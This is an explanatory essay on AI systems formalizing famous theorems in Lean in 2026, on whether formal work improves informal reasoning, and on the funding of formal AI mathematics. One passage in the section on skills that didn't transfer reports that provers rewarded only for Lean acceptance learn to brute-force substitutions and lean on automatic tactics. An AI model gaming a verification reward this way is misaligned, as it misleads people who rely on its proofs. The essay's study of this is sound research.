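Competition problems and textbook theorems are only a weak test of the argument, because the hardest mathematics has proofs hundreds of pages long, often in fields that Mathlib barely covers. Between August and November 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of several famous theorems of this kind, and for some of them the companies published how long each stage took.

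### Navier–Stokes

The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model produced a written proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable released model, then produced and checked the Lean version in 17 hours, about a fifth of the time that discovery took.

That ratio compares elapsed time, but step 1 of the argument is about effort. OpenAI counts roughly 130 billion output tokens for the work on Navier–Stokes but gives no separate count for the Lean stage, and it doesn't say how many copies of Astra worked on that stage. If far fewer than 10,000 did, translation used much less than a fifth as much computing. The 88 hours also measure the search only loosely. Nearly 100 of the agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, and OpenAI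 then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. If the two efforts began together, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted about 38 hours, and 17 hours is 45 percent of that.

A weaker model did the translating, which supports step 1 because it suggests that translating a proof takes less ability than finding one. This matters little for step 2, because anyone with access to both models can treat them as one system. But Astra had the advantage of an existing Lean statement of the problem, and it produced a guided proof, which departs from the paper in places.

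Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the whole effort at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for the Lean proof.

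A rival team had a similar experience with less computing. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for almost a year on related problems with several companies' models. Willison dates their breakthrough to August 15, and Quanta Magazine reports that by August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof that solutions of the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, so evidently a proof can be formalized in Lean even when it is unpleasant to read.

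### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project

Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians have accepted it ever since. Formalizing it therefore tests only translation. In the inheritance inequality, p is 1, so any failure would have been due to q.

Specialists expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a community effort since 2024, and the plan for its initial phase alone ran to 86 pages. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* that dozens of Claude agents finished a complete Lean proof in 11 days, from August 7 to 17, 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument.

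The agents ran on a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes. Six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the price Willison used for Astra, though Anthropic ran its own model and gives no dollar figure. Tokens from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a translation can cost much less than a major discovery, even when it has to build whole areas of theory.

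Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, gave the agents only occasional instructions about priorities, such as to get a theorem of Barry Mazur's done soon. His more important help was giving them software to organize the work, because a model's ability to translate was not enough at this scale. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia University had built with collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a map of how theorems depend on one another, stores statements separately from proofs so that Lean compiles faster, and describes each theorem in prose so that agents can find and reuse it. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory to which Peng belongs, describes the platform as a single tree of statements on which people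 and agents can work in parallel.

Anthropic says that a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Buzzard, whose own project the result overtook, reviewed the proof and said it showed that AI formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". He also considered it a big step towards formalizing the modern literature automatically, though that is a prediction.

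AxiomMath's translation of the Stacks Project, a collaborative online textbook of algebraic geometry, is similar in size to the Fermat proof. AxiomMath turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. The Fermat proof has about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's 129-page paper. Most of the difference is probably because Wiles could cite decades of theory that Claude had to formalize, while the Stacks Project proves most of what it uses.

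The two projects need different checks. The Fermat project has one target statement, which Mathlib already contained, so a program could confirm that Claude had proved the right theorem. A textbook has thousands of targets, and earlier audits of such translations classified between 18 and 42 percent of the statements as divergent. AxiomMath's coverage of the Stacks Project therefore depends on how many of its statements an independent specialist would accept, not on the number of lines. The company's prover is strong, and in early September 2026 it led Lean's public ranking for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

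### A proof that Lean checked before anyone could read it

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with a four-page note instead of a paper. According to the note, as reported in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work began on October 6 and the decisive combination of methods came on November 15. A day later he and Claude had a proof of a more general hypothesis, and on November 20 he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean. As unwire.hk points out, the general version covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not the wider families for which mathematicians conjecture the same thing.

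The public received the checked proof first and is still waiting for a readable one, which is the reverse of the order the argument assumes. Alpöge had a practical reason for this. He told Hindustan Times that the proof would be far too long for any human to check if it were printed out. Mint reports that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages, and that he admits he hasn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

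The informal arguments may still have come first, since Alpöge says that he and Claude formalized their arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one of Claude's contributions, which concerned a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity X in the argument. That is a mathematical idea and would make sense without Lean. Anthropic also says that many of Claude's recent results were formalized in parallel with their proofs. Such work has no separate translation stage, so the effort of finding a proof can't be cleanly divided from the effort of putting it into Lean.

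There is not yet an informal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in prose that readers have judged. Nobody outside can say whether Claude was able to prove it informally, because nobody can grade the 250,000 pages. The Riemann case is consistent with step 2 but is weak evidence for it, since nobody has separately measured the informal ability that supposedly carried over.

It also means that people now want translations from Lean to prose. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also reading a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. The remaining uncertainty about Alpöge's result is mostly about whether it will be recognized. On November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers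 a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Yang–Mills

OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills document has a Lean counterpart, at least for its central claim. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* puts the Lean code at around a million lines. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the committee of physicists that first withheld the document has since released it.

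The formalization was slow. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Columbia University blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model had a prose proof on September 9 and the company finished the Lean version 37 days later, on October 16. The announcement doesn't give a start date for the search. If the search was part of the effort launched on September 1 on all the open Millennium problems, finding the proof took at most eight days, and getting it into Lean took more than four times as long.

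| Result | Time to find the proof | Further time to a Lean proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations with a force | almost a year | at most 7 days | about 2% |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 40 days | at most 5 days | at most 13% |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 17 hours | 19% |
| Yang–Mills existence | at most 8 days, if the search began on September 1 | 37 days | at least 460% |

These are all elapsed times, and in the Euler and Riemann cases some of the formalization probably happened during the search. Even so, the Yang–Mills formalization took unusually long. The document's length can't fully explain this, since it is about seven times as long as the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper but took about 52 times as long to formalize. The amount of Lean doesn't explain it either, since the Lean proof of Fermat is 13 times longer than the Yang–Mills one and took 11 days. The argument may have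 been harder to make precise, the model may have had to repair it repeatedly, or OpenAI may have used fewer agents, but OpenAI's account doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

Because the work was long and complex, OpenAI postponed the announcement until the Lean version was complete. The system's informal proof was of little public use for over a month, which fits badly with the weak version of the argument, that the remaining gap is modest and predictable. Someone who relied on the Navier–Stokes ratio would have expected the Lean proof in under two days.

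The Lean statement is also in dispute. The official problem asks for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only existence. The committee of five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on November 10 that it was satisfied, although its members "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official description rules out. Weak existence means that a series of approximations has some limit, without establishing the limit's properties. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone".

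The kernel can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the million lines prove the theorem they state and still differ about whether that theorem is half of the Millennium problem. Specialists had agreed on Lean statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem years before the proofs arrived.

Some of the claims in the same document may have no Lean proof. It also covers quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks) and a model with a larger symmetry group, SU(5). The announcement dates the prose proof for chromodynamics to September 18 but gives a date for a finished formalization only for Yang–Mills. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the committee's assessments of both additions highly incomplete. Alpöge and a colleague, Ethan Sussman, also say they have a proof of Yang–Mills existence, in tens of thousands of pages that nobody has checked. Until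 somebody does, there is no way to tell whether the proof is wrong or shows informal ability that has not been formalized in Lean.

### The October manuscripts

Famous theorems attract unusual effort, so they may give too favourable a picture. OpenAI's release of October 6 is closer to routine work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its internal model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions and that more will follow.

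*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the release, 42 percent of the 372 results, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. The other 216 or so had only prose arguments. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, so even the 156 are provisional.

Known mistakes explain only a little of the gap. Even if the seventeen manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised all belonged to different families and none had a Lean proof, about 200 families would still have only prose proofs and no announced error. Those families may contain undiscovered errors, and OpenAI warns that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

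Cost is a more interesting candidate. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. The LeanMarathon runs described earlier formalized theorems from two research papers for between $189 and $624 each. If the October results are about as hard to formalize as those, translation costs about as much as discovery, and t/c is near 1.

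The effort of formalizing a proof depends on its length and on what the library lacks, and it doesn't fall just because a better model found the proof quickly. Suppose a proof costs $10,000 to find and $500 to formalize, so that t/c, the ratio of translation cost to discovery cost, is 0.05. If a new model finds the same proof for $500 and formalization gets no cheaper, t/c rises to 1. Even if translation improves every year, the first step of the argument becomes less true unless translation gets cheaper at least as fast as discovery does.

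Even at a ratio of 1, OpenAI could presumably have spent another $500 on each of the 372 results, so cost alone would not have stopped it from formalizing all of them. Its promise to add Lean proofs "as we obtain them" suggests that it was working through a queue and chose not to wait. For Yang–Mills, it had held back the prose until the Lean proof was ready. Most earlier results had arrived with both. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, noted in September that quite a few conjectures recently settled with AI had come with Lean proofs.

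Missing theory probably accounts for some of the 216 as well, since the collection covers most broad areas of mathematics and Mathlib does not. But the Fermat project shows that enough agents can build missing theory within days, and this doesn't always take a company's resources. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. For an obscure result that nobody needs urgently, missing definitions may still be reason enough to leave the proof in prose.

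OpenAI has not published a list of formalizations that it attempted and abandoned, so when a theorem has not been formalized, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI tried and failed or has not tried yet.

### One model, the same problems, prose and Lean

The most direct test of whether informal ability has carried over would have one system attempt the same problems in prose and in Lean, with the same budget for each. Specialists would grade the prose without knowing the Lean results. If the ability has carried over, there should be almost no problems that the system solves in prose but not in Lean.

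Nobody seems to have published such a test with a current model, and comparing scores from separate tests is no substitute. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include Tao, warns that prose and Lean benchmarks measure different things. A prose benchmark may require only a final answer or use a grading scheme, and a better score on it doesn't show that a model can write formal proofs. Models also differ in their training data, tools and computing budgets.

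Two existing results limit the size of the prose-only group. The first is Theo's record on PutnamBench, where 32 successes out of 32 imply a success rate in Lean above about 91 percent. Any problem it can solve only in prose is one it fails in Lean, so the prose-only group can't exceed about 9 percent. This is the best current evidence for inheritance on a fixed set of problems, although those problems already had Lean statements.

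The October collection gives a much looser upper limit on the share of results in research mathematics that can't be formalized with reasonable effort. After four days, 58 percent of the published results had only prose proofs. The true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 58 percent, because nobody knows how many of those results OpenAI had tried to formalize. The ten results it published in August don't narrow the range. All ten came with Lean proofs, but if OpenAI chose them for that reason, the failures would not appear.

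### What outsiders have repeated

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three ways to reproduce a result of this kind. One can rebuild the formal proof and check it again, rerun the process that produced it, or reconstruct the mathematical argument independently.

Outsiders have rebuilt and checked the Riemann proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, printed in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Sutherland's run of con-leche checked the exported proof in about three and a quarter minutes, and another independent checker, nanoda, took about 28. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the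 Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors.

In September the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let a few lines of nonsense pass as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents the bug as a joke about the 13 million lines of Claude's proof, but doesn't claim that the proof relied on it. Anthropic has published the whole proof, so anyone can check.

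The process behind these results is hard to reproduce independently. The Navier–Stokes search used a model that nobody outside OpenAI can run, and the Fermat proof used an internal Anthropic model. Peng, who ran the Fermat project, also helped build the platform it used, so the account from Columbia is not independent. The closest thing to a replication of the Navier–Stokes result is a stronger result that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced on November 20, but Alpöge works for a rival laboratory with its own unreleased models.

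The evidence for the first two steps therefore differs in quality. Anyone with a large enough computer can confirm that AI systems can put very hard theorems into Lean. For the cost and the failure rate, we have to rely on figures that the companies chose to publish about their own successes.

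## Whether formal work improves informal reasoning

Step 3 of the argument is that money spent on either kind of prover advances both. The 2026 results show that informal ability carries over into Lean, but step 3 holds only if work on Lean also makes models reason better in prose. Christian Szegedy made the best-known case for expecting this while he was at Google.

### Szegedy's loop

Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a machine could acquire general reasoning ability by learning to translate mathematics. Most mathematics exists only as prose, so the machine must learn from very few human-labelled examples. A translator proposes formal versions of the prose, and a prover tests them. If the prose states a theorem, a version that the prover can prove is more likely to be a correct translation. The translator then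 trains on the successful translations, and the prover trains on the new proofs. As both improve, they can take on harder texts. After enough rounds, the system should reason well in every branch of mathematics and computer science. The slides for his talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020), show the parts of this loop: a language model, a formal reasoning agent, a proof assistant, and bodies of informal and formal text.

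The prover's test is a weak filter because a mistranslation can also be provable. The loop would have counted Tao's mistranslated inequality as a success and trained on it. The claim that learning in mathematics will transfer to general reasoning is also a prediction, and the loop could work well in mathematics even if that prediction is wrong.

Later work supports the first half of the argument. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could perfectly translate 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that this early work also used translated statements to train provers, as Szegedy had proposed.

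But the translators were general language models that learned to translate as a by-product of training on huge amounts of text, rather than through the loop. Good informal reasoning also arrived before reliable translation. Google DeepMind switched from Lean to prose between its 2024 and 2025 Olympiad results and did better, while GPT-5.2 could still translate fewer than 20 percent of textbook statements into acceptable Lean in a single attempt. *Agda and machine learning* (mechvel, 2020) quotes Szegedy calling autoformalization the "fastest path" to machines that rival people in general reasoning, but the field has made considerable progress by a different path.

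Szegedy has since stressed a more modest mechanism. According to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he expects formal mathematics to supply the verifiable data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. Formal work could provide rewards during training or text to train on, and it could also help a model while it solves a problem.

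### Lean's verdict as a reward

When developers train a Lean prover, the reward is usually 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes. This teaches the model to write Lean. To reward a model for prose in the same way, somebody has to translate the prose into a form Lean can check.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JURY-RL* with three small models and 7,500 competition problems. A model answers each problem eight times in prose. The system takes the most common answer, writes a Lean statement that this answer is correct, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, every attempt that gave this answer earns a reward. If it doesn't, a fallback rule slightly penalizes the most common answer and rewards the more common of the other answers.

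They compared this with rewards from an answer key, a judge model and a majority vote. The table shows the average score for each reward on five informal mathematics tests, all with numerical answers.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Majority vote | 34.9% | 31.4% | 43.1% |
| Judge model | 37.3% | 31.4% | 43.8% |
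| Lean, no reward if no proof | 36.1% | 31.1% | 45.7% |
| Lean with the fallback rule | 39.1% | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| Answer key | 38.7% | 32.0% | 48.4% |

The full method beats the judge model by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Some of that gain comes from the fallback rule, since without it Lean beats the judge on only one of the three models. The main comparisons don't include a judge model with the same fallback, so they don't isolate Lean's contribution.

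Lean roughly ties with the answer key. In a separate summary, the paper reports a 1.5-point lead for Lean on Qwen2.5-7B, but this doesn't match the scores on the individual tests. A tie is encouraging for anyone who lacks an answer key, but it also means that Lean added little where a key exists. Lean's advantage should be greatest for proofs, which have no answer key, but this experiment did not test them.

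In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade proofs rather than write them. They had Claude models try to prove about 17,800 theorems, writing each step once in prose and once in Lean. They withheld Lean's error messages so that Claude wouldn't repair the mistakes they wanted to collect. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A second model discarded proofs that had failed only because of Lean's syntax. This left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, none labelled by humans.

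The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to grade the prose steps with no Lean in its input. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way and for the same number of updates on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for solutions to shorter problems. The tests measure accuracy differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test of grading | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
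|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

This is the clearest case of formal work improving an informal skill. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other four tests matter more. Training on Lean labels gives better results on three of them and worse results on ProcessBench, which consists of short solutions like those in PRM800K. This pattern could also arise because training on proofs helps a model grade proofs, whatever the source of the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on the same proofs with labels from a judge model, so they can't separate the two effects.

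The labels are also noisy. When Claude Opus 5 re-examined samples from the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps in each class to be sound. In many of these cases the mathematics was probably fine and only the Lean version had failed.

Better grading may not lead to much better problem solving. When the trained grader chose one proof out of 16 attempts at an Olympiad problem, it chose a correct one 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.2 percent for the grader trained on human labels and 32.4 percent for a random choice. Conversely, another copy of Qwen3-4B, trained to solve problems with numerical answers, improved from 30.0 to 47.5 percent on its own validation problems but became slightly worse at grading on all four outside tests. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their grader to reward a model that writes prose proofs, which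 would show whether better grading produces better proofs, but they have not tried it.

### Prose made from checked proofs

A developer could also translate Lean proofs into prose and train a model on the result. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) describes a system that produces such prose by putting each formal step into words and then summarizing the steps following the proof's structure. On university-level proofs, its prose captured 86 percent of the key points. The system also produced readable text for Mathlib proofs that had no prose version.

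However, no controlled experiment seems to show that training on prose made from Lean proofs improves informal reasoning. A good experiment would train two copies of a model on equal amounts of prose about the same theorems, one on prose made from Lean proofs and the other on proofs that a model had written directly, and then compare them on the same informal tests. The best-known uses of prose made from Lean are in translation. One example in Jiang and colleagues' survey is Herald, a project that added prose descriptions to Mathlib and used them to train a model to translate into Lean.

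Far more formal mathematics is available to turn into prose than a year ago. The Fermat, Stacks Project and Riemann formalizations together contain about 46 million lines of Lean, more than 17 times as much as Mathlib. But the first two mostly restate mathematics that people had already written down, so training a model on prose made from them would add little to training it on the originals. The Riemann proof contains new mathematics, but prose made from it would lose part of the guarantee of correctness, because the kernel has checked only the Lean, and a summary that leaves out 14 percent of the key points may omit one that the argument depends on.

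### Lean feedback during reasoning

A model can also use Lean while it works on a problem, with no further training. In *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model solves a problem in prose. A second model translates the problem and proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a judge model checks that the translation preserves the meaning. A prover then tries to prove the statement, using the prose solution as its plan. If Lean rejects the proof, the judge model decides whether the error is in the Lean code or the mathematics. Coding errors go back to the prover, while mathematical errors go back to the reasoning model, which receives Lean's error message and solves the problem again.

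In the headline result, K2-Horizon-7B, a small open model, solved 74.2 percent of 93 competition problems by itself and all of them inside this loop. But the comparison is unfair, because the model had only one attempt per problem by itself.

Leang and colleagues also ran a better control, in which the system made fresh attempts without seeing error messages and Lean only picked out the successful ones. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, this version solved 29 and the full loop solved all 30. So for problems of that difficulty, nearly all the benefit came from having several tries and a reliable way to recognize a good one. On the six problems of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, the version without feedback solved one and the full loop solved all six, which is a big difference, though the sample is small. The experiment doesn't include a more informative control,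 in which the error messages come from a model that reads the prose.

The improvement also depends on having Lean available. The loop doesn't change the reasoning model, so without Lean the model is no better at mathematics than before. Even inside the loop, Leang and colleagues found that the prose explanations of Olympiad problems could fall short of the Lean proofs, and they added another judge to send incomplete explanations back. Users get better answers, which is valuable, but this is not the spillover that step 3 requires.

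### Skills that didn't transfer

Learning to write Lean proofs may weaken a model's informal reasoning. In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared one Lean specialist, a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, with its base model. With suitable prompts, the specialist could still write ordinary solutions, but it scored 78.7 percent on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, compared with 83.6 for the base model. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 11.0 percent, compared with 16.7. With sixteen attempts per AIME problem, the specialist still trailed, at 40.9 percent to the base model's 46.7.

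Liang and colleagues blame the reward, because a prover that is rewarded only when Lean accepts its proof can learn to try many substitutions and let automatic tactics finish the proof. They show a leading prover doing this on an Olympiad problem. Their explanation is plausible, but their test doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since heavy training on any narrow kind of text can make a model worse at other things.

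Such losses may also be easy to reverse. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which had been trained on about 1.8 million formal examples. It scored close to zero on a test of using software tools, while its base model scored 89.4 percent. Training it on 100 examples of searching Mathlib raised its score to 83.8 percent, although the test had nothing to do with Lean, so the model had evidently kept the skill. The study tested tool use, not informal mathematics, so we don't know whether Kimina-Prover's losses would reverse as easily.

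Specialist provers can retain much informal ability that they didn't gain from Lean. In *FATE* (2025), mathematicians graded the prose reasoning that provers wrote before their Lean proofs of advanced algebra problems. On one set, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reasoned correctly on 39 percent of the problems in a single attempt, but produced valid Lean proofs for only 3 percent when given 64 attempts at each. Kimina-Prover's figures were 35 and 2 percent. Because these models had so little success in Lean, their informal ability probably came from their base models.

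Strong informal reasoners also don't seem to need Lean. Claude Opus 5 solved 98.9 percent of the 93 problems in the *Magenta* test in single attempts, without a proof assistant. Its training may have included some Lean, but other developers have found other ways to check proofs during training. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a trained verifier graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs as it learned to write them in prose.

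### What reliable translation would add

On this evidence, formal work does little to improve informal reasoning. A Lean-based reward improved problem solving by at most about 3 points over a judge model, and didn't consistently improve it over an answer key. Compared with using human labels, grading improved by 4 to 10 points on three outside tests and got worse by 8 on another. Training a model to specialize in Lean lowered its informal scores by about 5 points. All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The leading companies may know how Lean affects their largest models, but none seems to have published a controlled comparison.

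Reliable translation of statements should make the effect larger. About 98 percent of the proofs in LeanPRM start from two existing collections of Lean statements, and a good translator could add the theorems of every textbook and journal. It would also make the rewards more accurate. In *JURY-RL*, 15.5 percent of the answers that passed the Lean check were wrong, compared with 24.1 percent for the judge model. The Lean kernel is sound, so the wrong answers that passed its check came from errors in earlier stages, such as translation. In *Magenta*, 45.5 percent of the answers that the system certified on the AIME were wrong when it ran without the judge that compares each Lean statement with the problem.

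For problems with numerical answers, though, even perfect translation could do little more than reproduce the answer key. Translating proofs is more useful, but the translation has to be faithful, which is harder. Suppose a developer runs an autoformalizer on a million written proofs to find out which are correct. If it silently repairs mistakes, it will certify faulty proofs, and a model trained on them would learn that their errors are acceptable.

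LeanPRM avoids this by having a model write the prose and the Lean together, with no chance to repair either. It therefore can't label proofs that people have already written. For those, Szegedy's loop would need a translator that reproduces an author's mistakes, but current systems mostly correct them. Improvements in guided proof could even make written proofs harder to label correctly.

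## Whether money for one track also pays for the other

Step 3 of the argument, that money spent on either kind of prover advances both, can mean two things. A grant for Lean provers might also make models better at informal mathematics, which is spillover. Or informal research might produce good Lean provers without the grant, which would reduce the grant's additionality, meaning the progress it causes that would not have happened otherwise.

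For a funder who worries about informal ability, spillover is worse than low additionality, because it means that a grant for Lean provers also speeds up informal ability, whereas a grant with low additionality just achieves little.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose that a unit of money spent on informal research yields 1 unit of informal progress and r units of formal progress, and that a unit spent on formal research yields 1 unit of formal progress and s units of informal progress. If people spend I on informal research and F on formal research, then

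informal progress = I + sF

formal progress = F + rI.

In these equations, a grant of one unit to formal research adds one unit of formal progress whatever r is, but r determines how soon that progress would have come without the grant. Suppose general laboratories spend 100 units a year on informal research and nobody else spends anything. Formal progress then arrives at 100r units a year, so the grant brings it forward by 1/(100r) of a year. The grant also brings informal progress forward by s/100 of a year. The values of r and s below are illustrative and are not estimates.

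| r | s | Formal progress comes earlier by | Informal progress comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 36.5 days | 0.4 days |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 days | 0.4 days |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

When r and s are both 0.1, the two tracks are nearly separate, and the grant achieves a lot with almost no side effect. Raising r to 0.9 leaves the side effect unchanged but cuts the benefit to a ninth. If s is also 0.9, informal progress speeds up almost as much as formal progress.

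A unit given to informal research instead would bring both kinds of progress forward by 3.7 days in every row. So when r is 0.9 and s is 0.1, a funder who only wants Lean provers soon would get nearly the same result from either track. A funder who wants Lean provers without faster informal progress should still choose the formal grant, although it brings them forward by only four days. The choice makes little difference only when both r and s are high.

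The evidence so far best fits a high r and a low s. General models have formalized very hard theorems in Lean, while training on Lean has done little to improve informal problem solving in the small models tested. Some people who know the industry would put s higher. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of Amazon call the generation of Lean proofs "a key method for training models with lower error rates". They give no measurements and were announcing a donation to Lean, but they may have seen unpublished company results.

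The model also ignores how laboratories react to a grant. Suppose a laboratory was going to spend one unit on a Lean tool, and a donor pays for the tool instead. If the laboratory moves its own unit to informal research, formal research has the same money as before and informal research has one unit more, just as if the donor had given to informal research directly. This would happen even if s were zero. Laboratories probably don't adjust their budgets so exactly, but a redundant grant can be worse than no grant if it mainly adds money to informal research.

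### Who pays for formal work

Investors supply most of the money. Menlo Ventures led the largest round, for AxiomMath, which translated the Stacks Project. The stated purpose was commercial. AxiomMath wants to make sure that software written by AI is correct and secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Harmonic, which makes the Lean agent Aristotle, raised a smaller round that Nvidia joined in January 2026, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports. A third company, Pramaana Labs, announced its funding in June, according to the Lean FRO's *About* page.

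The main public funder is ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to have groups of AI agents model and verify critical systems such as power grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million.

Much of the philanthropic money comes from the trading firm XTX Markets and its founder, Alex Gerko. In July 2025 Gerko gave $5 million each to the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the Lean language, and a new Mathlib Initiative, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. XTX also pays for the AI for Math Fund, which makes grants of up to $1 million. The fund opened in December 2024 with $9 million, soon doubled that, and added $13.5 million in March 2026, according to Renaissance Philanthropy and the Human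 Computation Institute, a grantee.

| Recipient | Source of the money | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomMath | Investors led by Menlo Ventures | March 2026 | $200 million |
| Harmonic | Investors including Nvidia | January 2026 | $120 million |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | 2024 to 2027 | £59 million |
| AI for Math Fund | XTX Markets | December 2024 to March 2026 | $31.5 million |
| Pramaana Labs | Khosla Ventures | June 2026 | $27 million |
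| Lean centre at Carnegie Mellon | Charles Hoskinson | 2021 | $20 million |
| Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative | Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $10 million |
| Lean FRO | Simons Foundation International | 2023 | $5 million |
| Lean FRO | Harmonic | February 2026 | $300,000 |
| Lean FRO | Amazon | July 2026 | Not stated |

Amazon's gift is the largest in the Lean FRO's history, so it must exceed $5 million. The table adds up to about $490 million over five years, excluding that gift and converting pounds at $1.30.

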